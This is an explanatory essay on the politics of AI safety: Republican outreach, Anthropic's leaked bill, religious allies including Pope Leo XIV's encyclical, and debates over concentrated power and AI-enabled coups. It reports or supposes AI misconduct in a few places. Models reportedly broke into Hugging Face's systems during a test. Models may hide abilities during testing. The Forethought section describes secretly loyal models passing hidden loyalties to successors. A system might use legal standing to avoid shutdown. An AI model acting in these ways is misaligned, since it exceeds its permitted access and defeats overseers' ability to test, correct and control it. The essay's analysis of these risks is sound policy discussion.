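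The largest effort came in July 2026, when Public First Action, an AI safety advocacy nonprofit, announced a $15 million project to support Republicans in the midterms. This included more than $7 million for an opening round of advertisements featuring Senators Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), further advertisements would support a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter control of chips and other sensitive technology, and members who had kept preemption out of the defence bill.

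Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, is one of the group's founders. He told the Deseret News that his interest came from his time on the House Intelligence Committee, where he saw both the military value of AI and its risks. His three concerns were privacy, protecting children, and testing models before release (KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*). Only the last is distinctive of the AI safety field. He sounds like the kind of person AE Studio had asked for, someone who isn't repeating another movement's arguments. But the group had received $20 million from Anthropic earlier in 2026, so the project is weak evidence of how much conservatives themselves would spend on AI safety.

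### What moves Republican voters and legislators

Fortune (2026) reported that polls repeatedly find most Republican voters fear AI's effects on jobs, education and children's mental health. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that about 70% of both parties' supporters were "not excited" about AI, but conceded there could be many reasons.

Polls like these can't show which argument would change anyone's vote. A better test would give randomly chosen groups of Republicans different messages, about children, China, jobs or extinction, and compare their support for a specific law. Public First Action has set aside some of its $15 million for polling conservatives, which could pay for such a test, but an advocacy group has obvious reasons to publish only the encouraging results.

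The best evidence about legislators is what they did when something was at stake. Blackburn stopped opposing the moratorium once she thought children and musicians were protected, and opposed it again when she learned they weren't. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, wrote to Cruz because the moratorium would have undone a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. She wanted light regulation in general but told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids". The governors objected to losing their powers, and none of these politicians' objections depended on believing in superintelligence.

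AE Studio's meetings suggest that some Republicans will also respond to a direct account of the danger if the speaker seems to be on their side. The two findings may differ because a staffer in a private meeting can be curious about extinction, while a senator with a vote the next morning needs a reason that voters at home will recognise.

Congress still faces pressure to preempt state AI laws. Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit, bought advertisements urging Congress to follow Trump and pass a single federal standard, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Republicans who support state AI laws therefore have to disagree with the president, and so far most who have done so could cite a cause such as protecting children or states' rights.

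### Framing, pretence and silence

AE Studio advised the field to change its arguments and to find "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)". These two recommendations conflict when there are hardly any conservatives to send. A left-liberal who learns to talk about sovereignty and civilisation may say nothing false, but a Republican staffer who looks up that person's past donations may feel tricked.

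One reader of AE Studio's post saw no problem as long as the argument was honest and rested on beliefs the two sides shared. Others in effective altruism don't want to act like conservatives, and don't want conservatives who join to have to act like leftists. They would let each group make its own case to its own side, without much coordination. This avoids the charge of trickery, but it leaves very few people to make the case to Republicans.

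The moratorium fight made the question more pressing, because the winning arguments had little to do with the field's main concern. Some in the field think this is fine when the aim is to stop a bad bill, since any true objection to it is fair. Passing a good bill is harder, because legislators who vote for an AI law out of concern about deepfakes will probably write one that addresses only those. ARI describes the Take It Down Act of 2025, which deals with sexual deepfakes, as the most significant federal "AI safety law" so far, but many alignment researchers would say it has nothing to do with AI safety.

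*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* instead proposes that people in AI safety stay silent on other political causes. The essay imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth and then keeps tweeting about zoning. People would wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. Yet prominent people in AI safety regularly give their opinions on housing, the Middle East and campus culture. The essay accepts that the field can't avoid politics when it asks for export controls, licences or treaties, but argues that it should avoid all other politics. It recommends that organisations stay nonpartisan, that people say less about other causes the more public their role is, and that the field cultivate champions in both parties.

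The essay's main example is climate change, which became partisan even though "save the planet" was a universal message. It blames decades of work by fossil fuel companies to make climate look like a left-wing cause, solutions that happened to match what the left already wanted, and activists who also took up every other fashionable cause. One commenter found this too simple, since about half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action. The commenter expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right.

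People in AI safety would lose little by staying quiet online about unrelated political issues, and doing so would remove one reason for suspicion, but it would not have prevented the field's worst trouble with Republicans. Cruz attacked Biden's order over censorship and Kamala Harris, and his attack did not depend on anyone's tweets about issues like zoning. Donors' politics are also on public record, whatever their grantees say online.

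Another commenter opposed courting the right at all, arguing that the field's aversion to the left had done real damage, because people with a left-wing suspicion of profit would have stayed out of AI companies and worked against them. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes them poor allies for people who think it may end the world, and that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2028 anyway. Both could name exceptions, since Bernie Sanders talks about existential risk and so do some Republicans.

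### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws, and safety advocates were "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Bot Mutiny's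 *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

For people with AI safety's usual fears, the word "imminent" was the most damaging part of the draft. If a model hides its abilities during testing, or could help a terrorist who hasn't appeared yet, officials may not be able to prove an imminent risk until it is too late to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. He also feared that Congress would pass something weak and lose interest.

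Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft only put the company's published proposals into legal language, and that it left out some things Anthropic wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people take a bill in circulation to be what its author is asking for, and that Anthropic had therefore begun bargaining with a compromise he would have refused. Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

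Most of this quarrel was about what to demand in exchange for preemption. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, fought both bans in 2025 and also speaks for Public First Action. Yet in an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, he says that preemption is "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produces a "comprehensive federal approach". Anthropic would apparently have accepted preemption in exchange for less, even though it had funded a group that was rewarding Republicans for keeping preemption out of the defence bill.

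The field's defence of state laws is surprising given its members' politics. Technocratic liberals usually prefer a single national standard written by experts, and libertarians dislike regulation from states like California. The simplest explanation is that a Republican government had repealed the only federal rules, so only state laws were left to defend.

How much an advocate should ask for in return for accepting preemption depends largely on when they expect dangerous AI. For someone who expects it within three years, a three-year freeze on state laws covers the whole critical period, and the federal rules offered in exchange have to work almost immediately. Many companies were already publishing the safety plans that the California and New York laws require. Revanur values those laws less for the plans than for the officials and expertise they will bring to state governments, which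 could act quickly if the federal government doesn't. Preemption would remove that option even if the federal rules looked better on paper.

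## Secular researchers and religious allies

In October 2025 a former evangelical adviser to Donald Trump and an AI adviser to the pope signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Seven months later Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, to AI. People in AI safety sought out several of their religious allies, although most effective altruists and rationalists have no religion. Their secularism probably delayed these alliances only a little. It matters more to the disagreements that remain between the secular and religious sides, such as whether an AI system could ever deserve rights.

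### How secular the communities are

In *EA Survey 2022*, 79.8% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, about the same share as in 2019. The survey team has sometimes left the question out to save space and did not ask it in 2024.

LessWrong's readers are more secular still. In the 2023 census, 91% were atheists or agnostics of some kind, and only 20 of the 547 people who answered called themselves committed theists. Most of them had grown up in religious families:

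| | Respondent's own views | Family's views during childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist and not spiritual | 67.1% | 17.4% |
| Agnostic | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Atheist but spiritual | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Committed theist | 3.7% | 24.5% |
| Deist, pantheist or similar | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Lukewarm theist | 2.4% | 35.8% |
| Mixed or other | not offered | 6.5% |

Many rationalists therefore know religion from the inside, though people who have left a church may not be eager to work with one.

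Among Astral Codex Ten's readers, 77% were non-religious in 2025, compared with 27% of American adults in the 2024 General Social Survey. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller. The General Social Survey measures religious affiliation, while the blog's survey measures belief, so a lapsed Catholic could count as religious in the first but not the second. Many of the blog's readers also live in countries less religious than the United States.

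### Religious effective altruists

About a fifth of respondents to the 2022 EA Survey, or up to 720 people, were religious. Believers have formed their own groups, including Effective Altruism for Christians, EA for Jews and smaller networks for Muslims and Buddhists. Their traditions already include some of the duties that effective altruists promote. The drowning child in Peter Singer's thought experiment is much like the man the Good Samaritan rescues, and the movement's best-known pledge, to give away 10% of one's income, is a tithe.

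These groups are unlikely to help much with conservative churches. Even if all the survey's right-of-centre respondents were religious, they would be only about one in seven of its religious respondents. A commenter on the survey thought it would be extremely good if conservative Christians gave more effectively, but said this would "never ever happen under the aegis of EA" and would need separate institutions, built for and probably by people who put community first.

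### Where the beliefs conflict and overlap

Many AI researchers think a mind is a kind of computation that could run on chips as well as in a brain, while many religious people think a mind needs a soul, or at least a living body. The two groups can still cooperate on safety, because a machine can be dangerous without feeling anything, just as a chess program can beat people without, as far as anyone knows, wanting to.

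The two sides also have different hopes for the future. Nick Bostrom, whose writings drew many people into the field, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to promote using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Some technologists would welcome machines as humanity's successors. This can look like blasphemy to a Christian who believes that God made people in his own image. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes a Vatican document of January 2025 that called it idolatry to substitute "an artifact of human making" for God.

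In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 64% of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and only 5.5% towards duty-based ethics. Religious leaders more often hold that some acts are wrong whatever the result. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers did, a strict consequentialist would have a reason to use it, but the pope would still object to a machine deciding who should die. In practice, many consequentialists also want firm rules, because people often predict consequences badly and make excuses for what they do.

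Clergy and people in AI safety agree most about everyday harms. Clergy worry about children who confide in chatbots and workers whose jobs disappear, and people in AI safety mostly accept that these are real problems. Both groups also think it is reckless to create minds that their makers don't understand.

### The Future of Life Institute's outreach

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, began to court religious groups in 2024. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* says that about 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion, while a few people with "extremely unrepresentative beliefs" decide the future of AI. The earliest work it lists is a Hindu essay from May 2024. Essays from Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist writers followed, along with workshops in Cambridge and at the Museum of the Bible in Washington.

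At a Vatican forum in October 2024, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, asked the Catholic Church to draw a moral line between AI tools that help people and the pursuit of a "digital god" that might escape their control. The institute also helped organize meetings of Christian and Muslim leaders in Nigeria, 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi, and Latter-day Saints in Salt Lake City.

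It then offered religious groups up to $1.5 million in grants, with a deadline of February 2026. Effective altruism's opportunities board advertised them under the title *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges*. The institute has listed 16 winning projects, so the average grant was less than $94,000 if it stayed within the $1.5 million limit. The winners include the evangelical website the Gospel Coalition, the Catholic media organisation New Polity, Reform Jews, Islamic scholars in the Middle East and a network of about 350 churches. The institute has separately paid for AI teaching materials for pastors and imams, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

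The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges* required applicants to propose moral "red lines" for AI, though each group could choose its own. Applicants could not spend the money on lobbying, on candidates or on promoting positions unrelated to AI. The document warns of power in the hands of an "unrepresentative secular elite" and of handing decisions to "machines that lack a soul". The AI safety field is itself unrepresentative and mostly secular, and many of its members would not say that anything has a soul.

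The institute's requirement for red lines favours applicants who already think AI development should have limits, and a sceptic could suspect it of paying churches to repeat its opinions. But religious unease about AI began well before any of this money. Evangelicals published their own statement on AI in April 2019. Russell Moore, who then led the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, said that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI (Christianity Today (2019)). Several of the funded projects also have aims quite different from the institute's main fear. One, at the evangelical Wheaton College, will teach pastors about the spiritual and psychological dangers of AI companions.

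### The evangelical letter to Trump

On 21 May 2025, two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump published an open letter to him. Johnnie Moore (no relation to the Southern Baptist) runs a public relations firm and served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign. Samuel Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's first inauguration. The head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed. AE Studio had advised the AI safety field to find conservatives like these.

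The letter was at least partly the institute's project. The institute put it on its website and launched it at a conference where Tegmark and Moore shared a panel. Perrigo reported that the institute's representatives sent the letter to journalists.

The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) was much friendlier to Trump's policy than the pause letter would have been. It tells Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence" and asks him to convene a council, including ethicists and people of faith, to advise on what AI should do. The signatories did not want AI to slow down, and wrote of the race with other countries, "There is no alternative. We must win." But they opposed building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and the institute later gave grant applicants that sentence as an example of a red line.

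The last demand is hard to combine with the others, because the leading American companies were openly trying to build machines smarter than people. A country that refuses to build them can still win a race to make the best medical software, but not the race that Trump's advisers were describing. The letter didn't specify which race, which probably made it easier for Trump's supporters to sign.

Religious leaders also made requests unrelated to superintelligence. In June 2025 a coalition of faith leaders called Logos & Sofia (2025) wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The National Association of Evangelicals joined the letter, worried that states would be unable to write safeguards just as AI was entering schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes. Faith leaders sent a similar letter that November, when Republicans tried to add preemption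 of state AI laws to the defence bill. Like the populist Republicans who helped defeat the moratorium, they were defending protections that voters could easily understand.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's next big project, the Statement on Superintelligence, asked for much more. Released on 22 October 2025, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable. More than 800 people had signed by its release, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names some of the more surprising signatories and discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher.

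Three of the religious signatories were Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Moore had asked for an advisory council in May, but by October he supported a ban. He called creating superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Kim was milder, warning against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests that he might accept it with such parameters.

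Moore's word "immoral" could divide the allies later. The statement would allow superintelligence once the public wanted it and scientists agreed that it was safe. Many people in AI safety would welcome that, since they hope an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty. But someone who thinks that building one is wrong in itself would still have no reason to lift the ban. The two positions support the same policy only while nobody knows how to control superintelligence.

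The day after the statement came out, Moore and Kim signed another one with other Christian and Jewish leaders at a meeting in Rome hosted by the American Security Foundation (Christian Daily, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). The signatories wanted AI to remain under human control and agreed on five principles, including accuracy and transparency. Kim later wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI's opportunities are transformational and that people of faith must help to make it ethical (*A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, 2026). He seems to want a say in how companies develop AI at least as much as he wants them to stop.

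### Leo XIV and his visitors

The Catholic Church became interested in AI on its own. In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, persuaded Microsoft and IBM to sign a set of AI principles. Pope Francis told the G7 in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had led the Church during the Industrial Revolution.

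That September Benanti, a Vatican adviser, assembled a working group at the Vatican that included Tegmark and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The group appealed to Pope Leo for "moral red lines", including a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute wanted.

Leo presented his encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 25 May 2026. He was the first pope to present one in person, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026). Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what happens inside AI models, sat beside him. Fortune (2026) described Olah as a self-declared atheist.

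In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and political pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for moral voices "that the incentives cannot bend" to tell the companies when they were failing. He also asked the Church to think about how poor countries could share in AI's gains, what a good life would look like once AI was everywhere, and what kind of thing an AI model is.

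He did not ask for a ban or a slowdown. He said the religious leaders Anthropic had spoken to agreed that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". The Future of Life Institute wants them to reject the premise that it is coming. By then the two organisations were competing for the clergy's attention. Arab Times (2026) reported that Anthropic had been the most assertive company in courting faith leaders, some of whom had helped with the "constitution" that describes how its Claude models should behave. Brian Boyd, the institute's faith liaison in the United States, saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' efforts but also thought they had a moral obligation.

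Leo returned to the subject on 30 October 2026, when he addressed a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised. Tegmark and Russell had spoken at a private session beforehand, according to Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*. In his speech, Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, made five points:

- People can still choose AI's future, and should reject some uses of it.
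- Machines are tools, not persons.
- Humans must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.
- AI's benefits should reach those most in need.
- The world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put known ethical principles into practice.

The Pope called the last of these perhaps the most urgent, and the Associated Press put this in its headline, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). He also urged the governments due to meet in Geneva that November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

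Much of this suits the AI safety field, particularly the call for shared standards and independent oversight. Leo said that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences people can't foresee or control. But none of his five points mentioned superintelligence or extinction, and he did not endorse the ban the scientists had asked him to support a year earlier. He also warned that people who see AI merely as a race to be won may forget those left behind, whereas the evangelicals had told Trump that America must win. The field's religious allies therefore disagree about the race, much as its own hawks and treaty advocates do.

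### Whether secularism delayed the alliances

Secularism was probably not the main obstacle to working with churches, because the field didn't approach other outsiders much earlier. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, lists no religious work before 2024, but for most of that decade the field didn't campaign among unions, parents or Republicans either. The field's first big public campaign was the pause letter of March 2023, and the institute published its first religious essay 14 months later. AE Studio also began its meetings with Republicans in 2024. Secularism could explain a delay of about a year, though starting any new programme takes some of that time.

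If more AI safety researchers had been religious, they might have noticed the evangelical statement of 2019 and contacted the people behind it. But they would have had little to ask for, since most people in the field then thought public campaigns would do more harm than good.

The communities also didn't have to become more religious for the alliances to form. Most Astral Codex Ten readers who answered its survey still had no religion in 2025, the year of the letter to Trump and the Statement on Superintelligence. But by then ChatGPT had made the subject concrete for clergy, and one organisation had decided to employ people to talk to them. A few staff with the right contacts can do that work.

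### Rights for AI systems

The disagreement about AI minds is harder to set aside. The encyclical teaches that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and do not feel joy or pain. In his October speech, Leo XIV quoted this passage and criticised proposals to give such systems rights or legal personhood. He feared that this would obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed confronting a faceless entity.

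At the encyclical's presentation, Olah had described finding states inside AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". "Functionally" means that the states play a role in the model's behaviour similar to the role an emotion plays in a person's, which doesn't show that the model feels anything. Olah said he didn't know what the findings meant and asked for "ongoing discernment". The findings don't contradict the encyclical, but he left open a question that the encyclical had answered.

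People who think a mind is a computation will find it hard to rule out that some future system could suffer. If one could, a consequentialist would have no obvious reason to ignore its suffering just because the system ran on silicon.

Legal personhood doesn't depend on having feelings. Companies have it so that they can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. If an AI system had the same status, its maker might try to blame it for harm it caused, and a victim could win in court against a defendant with no money. That is close to Leo's fear, and an atheist can share it. People in AI safety have another reason to be wary, because a system that could own property or go to court to avoid being switched off would be harder to control.

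So the two sides could oppose legal personhood together while disagreeing about whether machines can feel. Good evidence that an AI system was suffering might end that agreement. Some secular researchers would then probably want legal protection for it, perhaps modeled on animal cruelty laws, which protect animals without making them persons. Catholics could accept such a law only if they first accepted that a machine can suffer, which would be hard to reconcile with the encyclical.

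## Fear of concentrated power

Most effective altruists and rationalists have political reasons to fear concentrated power. Left-liberals worry about monopolies, billionaires and leaders who ignore the courts, and libertarians worry about the state. Yet since 2023 critics have accused the AI safety field of helping a few companies and governments take control of AI. The field's best-known study of how someone could use AI to seize a country appeared only in April 2025. If the field chose its work according to its members' politics, that study should have appeared much sooner.

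### Licences, closed models and a single project

Several policies supported in the field would leave fewer people in charge of AI. A licensing system keeps out developers who can't get a licence. A closed model runs only on computers its owner controls, so the owner decides what it will do and for whom, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it.

The most drastic proposal was a worldwide monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international body that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits equitably among themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner later expected a national version, run by the US government to beat China. By 2026, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, was calling for a treaty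 to ban superintelligence altogether.

### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard (2023), who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, set out the critics' argument most fully in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and a regulator that might license them. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

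Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A company can satisfy a regulator who demands such a guarantee only by keeping the public away from the model itself and offering a narrow service like ChatGPT instead. The company's own people still have the full model, and they can retrain it for any purpose and use it to build the next one faster. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

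Anyone who wanted money or power would then have to get a full model. Large companies and most governments could train their own, which cost about $100 million at the time. Others could steal one, since a model is only a set of numbers, or bribe or blackmail the people who have access. Ambitious people would try to get jobs at the AI companies or on the licensing board, which Howard thought might become the most powerful group in the world. He feared a return to feudalism, with a small elite owning the computing power.

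Howard's argument against licensing doesn't require doubting how powerful AI will be. He thinks licensing will be an unnecessary nuisance if progress stalls, and a disaster if AI becomes as powerful as the AI safety field expects.

He wanted governments to regulate how people use models instead of how companies develop them. People who caused harm would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. He wanted powerful models to be open so that experts everywhere could study them and build defences. He compared this to the Enlightenment's gamble on giving everyone an education and a vote.

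Later events have weakened two of Howard's premises. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Howard could count testing as a use, but then a law regulating uses would have to cover much of development too. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. By 2026, as Amodei warned, AI was already speeding up its own development.

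### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shared Howard's fear of central control but also took the risk of extinction seriously. In a November 2023 essay, he warned that AI could let a board of five people rule a country. A dictator needs soldiers and police to follow orders, and some have refused at important moments, but an army of robots wouldn't refuse.

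Buterin asked people online whether they would rather see one group get highly advanced AI ten years before anyone else or see everyone wait ten years. He ran nine polls, varying the group and the website. A majority chose the delay every time, and in seven polls it won by at least two to one. People who follow a cryptocurrency founder probably distrust central authority more than most, so the polls are weak evidence about the general public. But they suggest that libertarian-leaning technologists may object more to a monopoly than to a delay.

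His own proposal was "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wanted people to speed up technologies that protect them without putting anyone in charge, such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines that any country can make, and software that is hard to hack. He argued that when attacking is easy, people turn to a strong protector, who may never give the power back, whereas easy defence, as in the mountains of Switzerland, lets them stay free without one. According to 80,000 Hours, people who wanted to speed up AI and their opponents both praised the essay.

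Unlike Howard, Buterin doubted that spreading AI widely would keep power balanced. Ethereum's developers had tried to stop any one program from dominating the network, and the leading program's share fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only through deliberate effort. He feared that an AI able to improve itself could leave its rivals behind before anyone restored the balance.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wrote that the most compelling objection he had heard came from people in AI safety, who told him that defences take decades to build and that superintelligence might be only a few years away. He first proposed legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI hacks into and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year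 or two.

To make the pause possible, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stopped it from running without fresh signatures each week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the three bodies could not favour one company or country, which is an advantage over a licensing board. But because the hardware would need all three signatures, any one body could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and could demand a great deal for its cooperation.

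Buterin had described d/acc as a pragmatic kind of techno-libertarianism. Like Yudkowsky, he came to accept a worldwide control on computing because of his beliefs about the danger of AI.

### The risks of letting AI spread

Howard argued that most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use powerful models to create and protect. That is true, but it may not prevent a disaster. If one person in ten million would start a plague given the means, and a billion people had an AI able to guide them through it, about a hundred would try. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) regards this as a recurring problem, because deeper understanding of the world gives people more power to damage it as well as to improve it.

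Open-weight models make such misuse harder to prevent because their developers can't recall them and users can train the safeguards away. Howard himself accepted that an open model can never offer the same guarantees as a closed one.

Whether open AI models are safe depends largely on whether they help defenders or attackers more. In computer security, the people who find a flaw can often repair it within days, but a new virus can spread around the world before anyone has made and distributed a vaccine. Someone could reasonably want models to be open for most purposes but want those that are good at designing viruses to stay closed. The uncontrolled spread of AI models could also lead to the tyranny that supporters of openness fear, because a frightened public might give emergency powers to whoever promised protection.

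Support for open-weight models crosses party lines. Some libertarians and left-wing critics of big technology companies want them for much the same reason. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warned of a "digital feudalism" in which people can't inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. Competition with China has added a nationalist argument. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) complains that the United States leads in AI overall but is falling behind in open weights. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was Chinese and about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, while the best American one was about six months behind. American restrictions on open models would therefore not stop people from getting strong ones, at least while Chinese companies keep releasing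 them.

Downloading a model also doesn't make someone as powerful as the company that built it. Windows on Theory points out that computers became smaller and more widely distributed in the 1970s, while AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger datacentres. A person who has free access to a model but only one computer can do far less with it than a company that can run a million copies.

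### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought, an Oxford research group with roots in effective altruism, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. The paper argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do so.

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, and mature democracies rarely have coups partly because soldiers expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, that protection would be gone. Strikes would achieve little, and the new ruler could even do without the people who had supported the coup. The plotters would not need to automate a whole army, because past coups have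 succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

AI systems could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under threat hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, the lawful commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both him and the law but don't specify what they should do when the two conflict, so some robots will carry out illegal orders.

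Secret loyalty would be harder to notice. If AI systems had replaced most of a company's engineers, the chief executive could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them were running military equipment. Inspectors who tested the military systems might be years too late, because the chief executive would have compromised earlier models inside the company. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but Forethought says such deception is still basic and easy to discover.

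The third risk is exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one company might run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. Because the copies could run around the clock, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Whoever controlled them could plan a political campaign, hack the army's robots or design new weapons in secret. Access could narrow as costs rose, weaker companies dropped out and AI replaced the researchers who now work with the newest models. A government that merged the leading companies into one project would narrow it further.

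Forethought recommends that companies:

- train models to refuse to help with coups, and to refuse to insert secret loyalties
- let independent groups audit the models, the training data and the code
- build security that even senior executives can't get around
- share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises them to avoid a single national project unless other dangers make one necessary. This position is closer to that of the field's critics than to MAGIC, though Forethought doesn't want to give everyone the strongest models.

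| | Who would have the strongest AI | Main protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | One international body | Joint backing by member states |
| Howard | Everyone | Open study of models, and liability for misuse |
| Buterin | Many people, with a pause in an emergency | Defensive technology |
| Forethought | Several companies, with access for outside institutions | Audits, limits on what models will do, several suppliers |

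The study is an argument supported by scenarios, and the AI it describes is far more capable than any that existed in 2025. Its weakest point is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup might also be strong enough to remove the safeguards first. Forethought admits this but replies that some safeguards would be hard for one person to remove, and that powerful people have good reason to restrain each other now, while they don't yet know which of them will end up with the most power.

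### Ngo's call for political thinking

Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the field was too naive about politics to see such dangers clearly. In a talk to effective altruists in Boston shortly before the 2024 election, he said that AI safety had become influential enough to do large-scale harm. He cited the environmental movement as a warning, since it had good intentions but, in his view, made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. He could imagine AI safety doing something similar by obstructing open models, slowing useful research with paperwork or centralising control of AI.

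Ngo saw two fears behind the arguments about AI. Some people fear anarchy, in which a few terrorists with a chatbot can kill millions, and they want central control. Others fear that officials or companies will use AI to control everyone else, and they want AI to be widely distributed. He associated the first group with Democrats and East Coast elites and the second with Republicans and Silicon Valley, and worried that AI safety would split the same way. He wanted institutions that both sides could trust, with checks and balances like those in the US Constitution. He thought AI might help run them, for example by giving neutral opinions in political disputes.

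Readers of the talk objected that the American left also fears concentrated power. It had spent years attacking technology monopolies, and it saw Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration as an attempt to gain personal control of the bureaucracy. Ngo agreed about corporate power but replied that political insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of the state. Steve Bannon and other Trump allies later wanted the government to approve powerful models before release, which also fits badly with Ngo's map.

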